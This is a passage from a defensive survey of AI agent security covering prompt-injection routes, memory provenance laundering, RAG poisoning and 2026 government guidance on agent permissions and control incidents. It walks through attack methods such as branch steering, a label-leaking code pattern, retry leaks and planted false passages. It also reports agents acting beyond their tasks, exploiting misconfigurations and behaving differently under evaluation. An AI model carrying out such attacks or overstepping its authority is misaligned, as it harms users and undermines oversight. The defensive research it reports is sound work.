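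A plan with more branches gives an attacker more ways to redirect the agent. Most plans for browsing the web include a step such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it". Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model detected a cookie notice at that spot, and the agent clicked it and opened a site the attacker had chosen. The researchers call this branch steering, and it worked without adding a step to the plan.

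CaMeL usually handles this with a policy, but a policy works only when the meaning of an action is clear. "Send this file to this address" has a clear meaning, while "click at this point" could log in, delete a file or open a malicious page. The developer can compare the screen with the page's underlying code, or use a second model to check the first one's reading of the screen, but Foerster and colleagues found ways to attack both checks. For agents that click, the requirement on false content therefore has to be a measured threshold, although the system's design still enforces the rule against new steps.

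### Leaks through side channels

A program can reveal a secret without sending it. If an agent emails a stranger only when an account balance exceeds a threshold, receiving the email reveals something about the balance, whatever the message says. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that labels that follow data but ignore branches are not enough for every plan. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this channel by making values also inherit labels from the conditions they depend on.

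Garby and colleagues describe a less direct route that still works. A program along these lines would use it:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(...)
```

When the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to false and labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true. The interpreter labels a variable only when the variable changes, so `rich` also keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. The last line therefore checks only a public value, and the email goes out.

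An attacker would have trouble exploiting this leak directly, because the privileged model writes the program and never sees the attacker's text. The leak matters more if a plan happens to have this shape, or if someone has tampered with the privileged model. It also shows that the guarantee depends on interpreter details that a reviewer could easily miss. Garby and colleagues found another such detail when they showed that inserting an untrusted value into fixed text made the result trusted.

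Retries can also leak data. When a program fails, CaMeL lets the privileged model try again, and the code that manages the retries does not track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that secret. Fourteen such answers would be enough to identify a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values. A limit on retries is therefore a security requirement.

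CaMeL has no proof that its labels catch every flow, and its authors call a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for later work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible types and error handling make programs hard to analyse, and proposes a simpler language designed for security. Garby and colleagues proved such a property for the language they used to write Randori. Their proof assumes that the developer has labelled every data source correctly, and it does not rule out a plan that endorses too much.

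### Labels lost between agents

Developers often divide work among several agents, one of which instructs the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent had the records summarised and told a notification agent, in effect, "send this summary to Julie", followed by the text of the summary.

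The first two agents kept to their plans. But the notification agent treated the coordinator as its user, so the whole message, including the hidden instruction, reached its privileged model as a trusted request. That model wrote a plan that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and prove that almost any system of this kind is vulnerable to it if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

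Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives the agents two channels. One carries instructions from the sender's trusted plan, and the other carries data with its labels. The receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instructions. In their tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 0.2 per cent to zero. It also made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was smaller with more capable models. For a developer with several agents, the requirement could read: "No value from a tool may appear in the instruction channel between agents." A tester can check this by putting a distinctive string in the database and searching the instructions for it.

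### Outside text that turns into a memory

The same loss of labels can happen over time within one agent. Many agents write short notes after a session for later use. An agent might read a web page on Monday, summarise it as a "memory", and retrieve that memory on Friday during another task. By then the page is no longer in the input, and the note may look like something the user said.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways an attacker can exploit this. Some attacks require access to the stored records, but others need only ordinary conversation with the agent or a web page that it visits. A filter that examines one session at a time can't check the malicious page and the later tool call together.

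The problem can arise without an attacker. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim with more confidence than the user had. Deleting the original source may not help much. Shang and colleagues studied agents that learn new skills from old ones, and found that removing the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance unless everything derived from them was removed too.

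Three preprints from 2026 propose ways to keep the original label attached. The evidence for all three comes from their developers' own tests on benchmarks and in sandboxes, not in products with real users. By contrast, Garby and colleagues have examined CaMeL independently. A team adopting one of the newer systems should expect to repeat the tests on its own agent.

### The non-amplification firewall

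*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page containing the instruction "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup". An agent might store this as "user workflow memory: resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup", which keeps the instruction but attributes it to the user. The stored note contains nothing that a filter for malicious text would recognise.

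Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) stores the origin of each memory in separate fields that the model cannot write. It ranks origins from least to most trusted: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. A claim *q* in a memory has no more authority than the weakest source that supports it:

auth(*q*) ≤ min{auth(*o*₁), …, auth(*o*ₙ)}

where *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the observations behind the claim. Summarising therefore cannot raise the authority of a text, which is why the developers speak of non-amplification. Only a recorded event, such as the user confirming that particular action on that particular target, can raise it.

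Before a tool call, the firewall finds the memories that support its arguments, such as the account number or the recipient, and compares their authority with the risk of the action. A memory from an external source is enough for reading. Moving to another page requires user history, while purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require the user's confirmation. If several memories could have supplied an argument, the firewall uses the authority of the least trusted one.

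In each test, a model first read outside text and wrote a memory. The agent then retrieved the memory and might carry out a risky action. Xu and colleagues used 84 invented cases, 120 based on AgentDojo and 25 in a small web server, where an attack counted only if it changed something. They also used larger sets of recorded tasks and web pages. With no defence and Qwen2.5-14B writing the memories, 93 per cent of attacks on the invented cases succeeded. On the recorded tasks, a content filter still let through 52 per cent of attacks. With PPMF, no attack succeeded in any of these tests, and every legitimate action in the three smaller sets went ahead.

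These perfect scores mainly confirm that the code applies its rule. The firewall decides by looking for a record of the user's confirmation, and in the tests the legitimate actions had that record and the malicious ones did not. Its performance in a real product would depend heavily on whether the records were right, which Xu and colleagues tested in part. When they removed 20 per cent of the provenance records, still no attack succeeded, but only 81 per cent of the legitimate actions went through. When they forged 10 per cent of the confirmations, about 9 per cent of attacks succeeded. When they labelled 10 per cent of risky actions as harmless, about 11 per cent of attacks succeeded.

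The firewall is therefore about as reliable as its records. A developer who uses it needs a further requirement, such as "Only the confirmation dialog can create a confirmation record, and nothing can edit one afterwards." The tests did not measure whether people would tire of confirming, or whether an attacker could persuade a user to give a genuine confirmation. They also did not fully cover series of low-risk actions that together do serious harm.

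Measuring only successful attacks can understate the risk. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, 8 per cent of attacks based on AgentDojo led to a harmful action, but 99 per cent of the memories presented the outside text as the user's own history or as an established procedure. A more capable or more obedient agent might have acted on those memories.

### MemLineage

PPMF relies on the platform to record which observations a memory came from. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, consider longer chains, in which an agent summarises a web page, later summarises its own summary, and so on. A digital signature on the last summary would be valid, since the agent wrote it, but would not identify the original web page.

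MemLineage signs every memory and also records which earlier memories the model was reading when it wrote the new one. Each link from a parent *p* to a new memory *c* has a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced it. Trust is a number from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number is worse. The new memory takes the worst value among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

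trust(*c*) = max{trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ}

If every link in a chain exceeds the threshold, the system treats the last memory as untrusted, like the original web page. Before a sensitive tool call, it refuses arguments that depend on such a memory. It can also ask the user or substitute a value from a trusted source. For example, if a to-do list from outside mentions a payment, the system can't take the recipient from that list but can take it from a trusted bill.

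It is uncertain how much weight to give each parent memory's influence on a new note. The simplest method gives full weight to every memory in the model's context. An attacker can't manipulate this method into dropping a link, but it marks many harmless notes as untrusted. A second method uses another LLM to score each parent's influence, which exposes that LLM to the attacker's text. A third uses the model's internal attention values, which requires access to its parameters.

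If the scores start at 0.9 and are multiplied by 0.7 with each further summary, the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, and a threshold of 0.3 would ignore it. MemLineage labels a memory as trusted when it has no parent above the threshold, so the attacker's text would be labelled as trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative because it does not invent an untrusted ancestor, but it is the risky choice for a security control. They allow a deployment to reverse the default, which causes more false alarms, and they advise a threshold of 0.1 or lower for chains of five.

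The main test of MemLineage used a scripted agent and three scripted attacks, with no live model. All three attacks succeeded with no defence. Signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou also ran a live model on six pairs of task and attack from AgentDojo's bank. With ordinary settings and no defence, one of the six attacks succeeded. After they made the agent easier to fool, all six succeeded without a defence and none with MemLineage. With only six attempts, the true success rate against MemLineage in this setup could still be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

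The scripted attacks did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew the threshold could try to write text that influences a summary while scoring below it, and the main test did not measure how often that would work. MemLineage also assumes that nobody can steal the signing keys or tamper with the computer that runs the agent. Its checks take less than a millisecond each, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, although scoring influence with a second model requires an extra model call for every memory written.

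### PACE

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who may also have written the descriptions of the agent's tools. A reviewer who approves a tool in advance may be unable to detect this. Suppose two email tools have identical code, but one description has instructions for the model to fill in a fixed template, and the other has instructions to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who sees only the code has to treat both tools alike, so the paper places the permission decision immediately before each tool call, when the actual message is available.

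PACE (Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement) then makes two checks. The first uses a graph of everything the agent has read and done to trace whether untrusted or secret data could have influenced the call. PACE treats stored memories, web pages and tool results as untrusted, along with anything derived from them. The second check compares the effects of the call with what the user's authenticated request allows, including the recipient, the amount and the expiry date. Only the request can grant authority, so a memory that appears to record the user's wishes grants none. This is simpler than tracing each memory's origin, but it means an agent can't justify an action today with a genuine preference the user expressed last week.

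Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with models from three families. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. PACE reduced the agents' usefulness by at most three percentage points. In a smaller test, an attacker who adapted to the defence achieved none of 30 goals that the user had not authorised. A test of that size supports only the claim that the attack success rate is below about 10 per cent.

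They proved their strongest guarantee for one version of the system but measured usefulness on another. In the certified version, a call blocked by the first check stays blocked. The tested version may restore such a call if the second check approves it, and may repair a call and run it without checking it again. The search for copied secrets recognises a fixed set of encodings but can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a secret split into pieces.

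Li and colleagues also tested PACE on 1,167 paired cases, removing its parts one at a time. Most of the protection came from comparing effects with the user's request, and much less came from tracing influence. This suggests that a team with limited time should write down what each request may do, such as whom it may pay and how much, before working on tracing the history of the data.

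## Government guidance on agent permissions in 2026

Government agencies began to advise organisations on agent permissions in 2026. The broadest guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In October, NIST published ten principles for agent identity, and NIST, NSA and CISA issued practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test agents. None of this advice is binding. The agencies considered different adversaries, including outsiders, employees and the agent itself, which affects the permission rules they recommend.

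### Five groups of risk

The May guidance from six agencies sorts the risks into five groups and illustrates each with a scenario. It rarely explains how to test its recommendations, so the tests below are suggestions.

| Group | Scenario | Source of harm | Permission rule | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and gains a procurement agent's power to change contracts and approve payments | Outsider | The agent has only the access its task needs | Use the agent's account to approve a payment outside its task; the call fails |
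| Design and configuration | An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and a support agent goes on relying on permission checks from start-up | Outsider | The system checks permission at every call | Withdraw a permission during a session; the next call fails |
| Behaviour | An employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs | Insider | A request to delete logs waits for human review | Request a deletion from an ordinary account; the logs remain |
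| Structure | Agents overload the system with repeated handovers, believe each other's false outputs and select a harmful tool | Faulty design, then possibly an outsider | Agents can call only approved tools and versions | Offer an unlisted tool; the call fails |
| Accountability | Several agents together produce a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | No attacker | Each agent has its own identity, and one log covers them all | Trace a sample payment to an agent and a person |

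In three of these scenarios, the organisation had given an agent or one of its components far more access than the task required, so the carelessness that concerns the agencies is mostly the organisation's own. The procurement scenario also shows why monitoring can't make up for excessive access. The attacker approves payments under the identity of an agent that normally approves them, so the audit log looks legitimate and an alarm tuned to unusual behaviour may not go off.

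The agencies also consider harm that an agent causes without being attacked or told to cause it. In their example, an agent with the goal of keeping a system running for as long as possible disables security updates to avoid restarts. They also warn that some agents behave differently under evaluation, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in use. Denying the agent's account permission to disable updates avoids relying on that evidence.

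Some of the recommendations are harder to turn into requirements. The agencies want LLM agents to consider how trustworthy a data source is, but this leaves the decision to the model that an attacker is trying to mislead. They also suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. If those agents run on the same model or read the same malicious text, they may well make the same mistake. The agencies write that the limits of current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

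The agencies' simplest rule is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed it would not let agents approve payments and would need much less of the other advice. The agencies seem to expect agents' tasks to expand, since they also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself. A developer can write that as a requirement only after listing which actions count as risky. The agencies suggest classifying each action by its impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it.

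### Agent identity and short-lived credentials

Many agents work under a person's account. An employee gives the agent a password, or runs it on a laptop where the employee has already logged in, and other systems then record the agent's actions as the employee's. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, Fisher and Galluzzo criticise this practice because it leaves nobody clearly accountable. They also object to long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that give anyone who presents them access to a service. Agents carry these keys between tools, often leaving them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

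The alternative is to give each agent its own identity and credentials that soon expire. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, describes how this can work:

1. An employee gives the agent a task. This creates a token tied to the employee and the running agent, with a permitted purpose and scope.
2. When the agent needs, say, the customer database, the software around the model exchanges the token for a narrower credential that covers a specific resource and action.
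3. The database checks the credential and its own rules before it acts, and the credential expires soon afterwards.

Credentials should stay out of the model's input, so that a malicious email can't cause the model to reveal them. An attacker might still copy a token as it travels over the network. NIST points to protocols such as DPoP, in which the sender must also prove possession of a secret key, so a copied token does not grant access on its own.

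Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but they do little against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can still obtain new credentials. The scope of the credential matters more against injection than its lifetime, since an agent with a five-minute token that lets it pay anyone has enough time to make a fraudulent payment.

Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Clancy set out NIST's ten tenets on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets give every agent an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans become involved as the stakes rise. The agent's permissions are separate from its decisions about what to try, and it cannot alter the record of its actions. The threats are impersonation,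 stolen credentials, gradually growing privileges and prompt injection.

Stopping a confused deputy requires several of the tenets together. A junior employee might ask a payroll agent for a director's salary. If the agent queries the database under its own account alone, the database returns the salary because that account is trusted. With delegation, the query also carries the employee's identity, and least privilege limits what the agent can request for that employee. The access decision comes from a deterministic policy outside the model, so the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. A tester can therefore submit the query as the junior employee and confirm that it fails.

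The tenets are principles, so a developer must add details to make them testable. "Access is temporary" could become "Every agent credential expires within 15 minutes and works for one resource only". A tester would then check that the system refuses an expired credential, and a current one used at the wrong resource. Involving humans "when the stakes rise" can be tested only once someone lists the actions that require it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans a practice guide with example systems. This guide is separate from its control overlays, which adapt an existing catalogue of security controls to AI.

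Online shops and other consumer services face a harder problem because they don't control their customers' agents and may be unable to tell an agent from its owner when both use the same password. Fisher and Galluzzo think people will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

Most of the threats behind the tenets come from outsiders, but Fisher and Galluzzo had already described in August a threat that comes from the agent itself. An agent that tries many routes to a goal may exploit a software flaw, or find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. The organisation therefore has to find and remove old credentials elsewhere in its systems as well as keep the agent's own permissions narrow.

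### The agent as the adversary

AI developers disclosed during 2026 that their agents had taken unauthorised actions in tests, which overturned the assumption that an agent stays within its task unless someone attacks or misuses it. On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for such incidents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a September executive order requires US federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The term does not mean that the systems are more intelligent than people.

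National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the practices' central definition. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's task limits or means of human oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes both kinds of incident.

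The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. These organisations should design their controls to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This is a stronger assumption than in the May guidance, where most scenarios need an attacker or a faulty design. A developer who accepts it can't dismiss a permissions gap just because no outsider knows about it.

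The permission rules follow from that expectation. Each agent gets access only to the information and tools its task requires, and can reach only network addresses on a strict list, through a gateway the operator monitors. Where possible, the operator uses infrastructure once and then discards it, which makes it harder for an agent to leave behind code that restores its access later. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should watch particularly for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring.

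These rules are among the easiest in the official advice to test. Before restarting agents after an incident, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network list, shutdown mechanism and permission restrictions all work. The operator can also replay the agent's recorded actions to see whether the new controls would have caught them. A replay covers only the route the agent took last time, and an agent that searches for gaps may find another, so the agencies also want people and AI systems to attack the controls before use. AI attackers should be used only where their stray actions could not harm critical systems. Decoys placed outside the permitted area can reveal an agent that has left it.

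The agencies also say that training runs and evaluations should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the remaining risk, and that the operator should document any risk it accepts when restarting.

### Incidents caused by prompt injection

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the definition of a control incident leaves out prompt injection. He is right about the wording. The Vanguard USA quotes the joint publication, which defines an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it, and National Law Review reads it the same way. So if an agent sends out private files uninstructed, the agencies may count it as a control incident, but not if hidden text on a web page made the agent do it.

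The exclusion makes little difference to the permission rules, since a strict list of network addresses blocks an unlisted destination in both cases. It matters more for classifying and reporting incidents. The agencies ask organisations to share information about control incidents voluntarily, while an injection attack may fall under ordinary cybersecurity reporting. An investigator may not know at first which kind of incident it is. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a NIST workshop in May that investigators also struggle to reproduce incidents, because a model may respond differently under similar conditions. To apply the definition, an operator therefore needs a record of everything the agent read.

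MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plan to update its general guidance with a section on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

The Mitiga co-founder also complains that the list of things to monitor covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not identities and access tokens. A company that an outside agent has broken into may see only the logins and tokens, because the rest of the evidence is on the developer's computers. He advises companies to keep their own logs for longer. Many keep them for 90 days, he writes, while one developer took about four months to confirm a breach. His firm may benefit from this advice, but the gap he describes is real for organisations that do not run the agent. At a later stage, the practices do call for revoking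 any credentials that the agent accessed.

Revoking an agent's credentials is a separate step from stopping the agent. Participants in the NIST workshop noted that isolating one computer may not contain an agent connected to several services. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a token does not stop work already under way. A tester can check for tokens that are still valid by stopping an agent and then presenting each of its tokens to the service that accepted it.

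### Approval fatigue and flight plans

The May guidance recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before an agent carries them out. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

Fisher and Galluzzo warn against relying too heavily on such approvals. They compare the problem to attacks on login systems in which an attacker repeatedly sends confirmation requests until the account's owner accepts one. An agent that constantly asks for permission can get its users into the habit of clicking "allow", even without an attacker. If an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and asks about each one, at ten seconds per request the user spends over half an hour a day on approvals.

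An agent's questions can also be a risk. The Model Context Protocol lets agents ask a user for more information during a task. This helps when an instruction is unclear, but an agent could also ask for a password and then act as the user. The protocol's documentation warns developers not to request sensitive information this way.

NIST mentions one alternative, a "flight plan" of actions approved in advance. @IT, a Japanese technology publication, describes the idea as defining the permitted range of actions beforehand and stopping the agent if it goes outside it. The user then makes one decision about the whole task and can give it proper attention. A tester can check the limit by having the agent attempt an action outside the plan.

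NIST gives few details. As with CaMeL, false text can do harm within a valid plan, so a plan to pay an invoice would have to specify the payee and a maximum amount, and the agent would have to stop and ask when the invoice differs. Plans suit routine work better than open-ended research, where the user can't know in advance what the agent will need.

Officials disagreed about human approval at a conference in Washington on 21 October. MeriTalk reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, wanted a human "always" in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies with fewer staff and limited contract support could keep a person involved at every step. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back. The disagreement may be narrow, because a person can oversee an agent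 without approving each call. In a July notice, ASD (2026) recommended live monitoring, alerts and a way to halt agents, none of which requires frequent approval requests.

Monitoring can't replace approval for actions that nobody can undo. A person who sees an agent send confidential files to a stranger can stop it from sending more, but can't retrieve the files already sent. An organisation can require approval for such actions and rely on permissions and monitoring for the rest.

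The argument against frequent approvals relies mostly on the comparison with login requests, and neither official offered measurements. An organisation could measure how often its own reviewers miss harmful requests by mixing harmful test requests, which the system would never carry out, with the real ones. If reviewers reject all of 60 independent test requests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share they miss is about 5 per cent. This bound applies to similar requests and a similar daily workload.

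### OpenAI's enterprise guide

OpenAI also reserves independent approval for consequential actions. Its guide describes an invoice-processing agent that detects that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier is acceptable and the price is within the payment limit, but renewing a contract was not part of the task. The payment system therefore needs to check what the task authorises as well as the payee and the amount.

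OpenAI proposes deciding where approval belongs by looking at the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If an agent can pay invoices of up to £500 without approval, and 40 such payments can go through before anyone reviews them, the maximum loss is £20,000. A limit on individual payments alone would not prevent this, so the developer also needs a limit on the total.

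OpenAI's tests focus on whether an attack takes effect. In one example, text in a code repository tells a coding agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent may propose the change, but it has no authority to merge it, and the repository's rules should block it. The tester plants the malicious text and traces the attempt as far as the affected system. The control passes if the change never takes effect, even if the agent followed the malicious text. OpenAI also recommends testing tools individually and in combination. When an update gives an existing tool a new capability, that capability should stay off until its owner has reviewed it.

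Most of OpenAI's advice agrees with the official advice. The main difference is how much work agents should do. The agencies behind the May guidance would limit them to low-risk tasks, while OpenAI, which sells agents, describes them handling invoices and customer records and expects companies to expand their use as evidence builds up. OpenAI also qualifies some of its advice with "when possible" or "where supported". A requirement can't include those words, because a tester couldn't tell whether the exception applied.

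OpenAI asks companies to plan for agents that are "mistaken or misaligned" as well as manipulated ones, so its threat model includes both outside attackers and the agent itself. It defines an agent incident as any failure or misuse that causes, or could plausibly cause, an unauthorised effect. This definition covers prompt injection, which the October definition leaves out, and lets responders start work before they know whether anyone instructed the agent. It is probably the more practical definition for a company that uses agents but doesn't train them.

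## Poisoned document collections and the verification of sources

Tool permissions limit what an agent can do, but an assistant without tools can still repeat false claims from a document to someone who trusts it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added only five short texts to a collection of 2.7 million for each question they targeted, and the system gave their chosen wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Provenance requirements aim to keep such texts out of a collection, or to limit the damage when one gets in.

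### How PoisonedRAG works

The attacker in this study can't read the collection or query the model that writes the answers. But they can add a few texts to the collection, for example by editing a Wikipedia page, putting up a website that a crawler will visit, or uploading a file as an employee. In the harder of two settings, called black-box, they know nothing about the retriever, the program that selects passages. In the easier setting, they can read the retriever's parameters, which is realistic if the system uses a published retriever.

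A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retriever must select it for the target question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part of the text for each condition. They had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and checked that a model given only that passage would give the answer. They then put the question itself in front of the passage, because retrievers favour text that resembles the question. In their example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the text states that Tim Cook left Apple to become OpenAI's chief executive. The text contains no instructions, so a filter for prompt injections would not detect it.

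They tested 100 questions on each of three collections. These are the black-box results with Google's PaLM 2 model:

| Collection | Texts | Correct answers with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

On Natural Questions, planted text containing only the question was almost always retrieved but produced the false answer only 3 per cent of the time. Planting the false text without the question succeeded 69 per cent of the time. A large collection gave little protection, since the attack still worked on at least 94 per cent of questions when the collection held 21 million Wikipedia passages.

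Much of this success came from the attacker planting five passages for each question, as many as the system retrieved. On Natural Questions, about 96 per cent of the passages given to the model were the attacker's. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five.

### Results on more realistic collections

The attack succeeds much less often when the collection contains more texts with the correct answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and 7 defences. In their set-up, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 62 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, but only 11 per cent after they added more such texts. On HotpotQA, its success rate fell from 81 to 20 per cent. A company's own collection may have only one page on a subject, though, which is closer to the conditions in which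 the attack succeeded more often.

Some later attacks are more effective against competing passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question. One version still succeeded 50 per cent of the time on the enlarged Natural Questions collection, down from 88 per cent. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) says that CorruptRAG presents the false answer as a correction that "the latest data confirms". This may make genuine passages look out of date.

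The attacker also has to guess what people will ask. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) reports that PoisonedRAG failed on Natural Questions when the attacker had only a stand-in for the real question, although it had some success on HotpotQA, where the questions resemble each other. Zou and colleagues had found that PoisonedRAG still worked when the question was reworded, with success rates of 79 to 93 per cent. The results probably differ because a reworded question is much closer to the original than a stand-in is. In either case, a help desk that is asked "how do I reset my password?" every day is an easy target because the attacker can predict the question.

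Most working systems also split documents into passages and use a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages by how well they answer the question. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that splitting and reranking weaken older attacks considerably, but that an attack designed for such systems regains effectiveness. *Confundo* (2026) likewise reports that existing attacks work mainly on documents too short to split. A team therefore can't rely on splitting for protection, especially if outsiders can add short texts such as comments or reviews.

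The choice of retrieval method can also help defend against poisoning. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested 50 attacks on 67,941 documents from a security forum. The attacker optimised the planted texts for a retriever that searches by meaning, and that retriever selected them in 38 per cent of the attacks. When Thornton added keyword search, none of the attacks succeeded. This is one independent researcher's result for one kind of attack, and a planted text that opens with the user's own question would probably rank highly in a keyword search.

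The benefit of using better models is less clear. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading models of early 2025 were still highly vulnerable to poisoned passages. A model can sometimes detect that a passage contradicts what it learned in training, but people use retrieval mostly for facts the model never learned, such as last week's prices.

### Why a filter's reported accuracy can mislead

Many developers try to detect planted texts after retrieval, before the model reads them. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of such defences. At least eight used planted texts that contained the target question word for word, like those in PoisonedRAG. A filter can score well on these texts by detecting the copied question, but an attacker can leave the question out.

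Kumar and Sahaym checked this with RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt. The filter missed 19 per cent of PoisonedRAG's texts in their original form. After they deleted the copied question and changed nothing else, the filter missed 76 per cent, and the retriever still selected 93 per cent of the texts.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations also gave no false-positive rate, the share of legitimate documents that the filter rejects at the setting in use. A filter can catch every planted document by rejecting everything, so a requirement for a filter needs both error rates, measured at the same setting. It also needs a description of how the testers made the planted documents. Kumar and Sahaym built a detector, and an attacker who knew its design got 98 per cent of the planted documents past it.

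### Planted instructions on public web pages

These experiments show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone tries. In 2026, Google searched several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages. Google's analysts looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, used the Gemini model to assess whether each one was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection.

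The remaining instructions were mostly unsophisticated. Some were pranks that told an AI assistant to change its tone. Others promoted a business, were meant to keep AI systems away or asked them to add context to a summary. A few were meant to steal data, and several told the assistant to delete the user's files, but Google thought these unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base.

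In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one address in 100,000. Most of the instructions came from a few templates. In 5,200 tests with 13 models, the models obeyed at most 8 per cent of the time, and smaller models reading plain text obeyed most often.

About 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. This supports a simple structural requirement: "The indexer stores only text that a visitor to the page could see." A tester can put a distinctive phrase in a hidden comment and search the index for it. The test should also cover text that the browser displays but a visitor can't see, such as white text on a white background, because Khodayari and colleagues also found many instructions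 hidden this way.

Both searches looked for instructions, but PoisonedRAG plants false statements, which look like ordinary prose. Searching for "ignore previous instructions" can't find these, so neither search can show how many false pages people have written to mislead AI systems.

### Approved sources and records of origin

The first control is to decide which sources the collection may take documents from. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list approved sources among the defences against an attacker who controls outside content. A tester can submit a document from an unlisted source and confirm that the indexer rejects it.

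Approval shows that somebody judged the source acceptable on a particular day, but it is little evidence about a page that has changed since. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents, so approving Wikipedia also means approving its editors. For a source that many people can edit, the organisation can approve a fixed version and review changes before indexing them, although answers will then lag behind the source.

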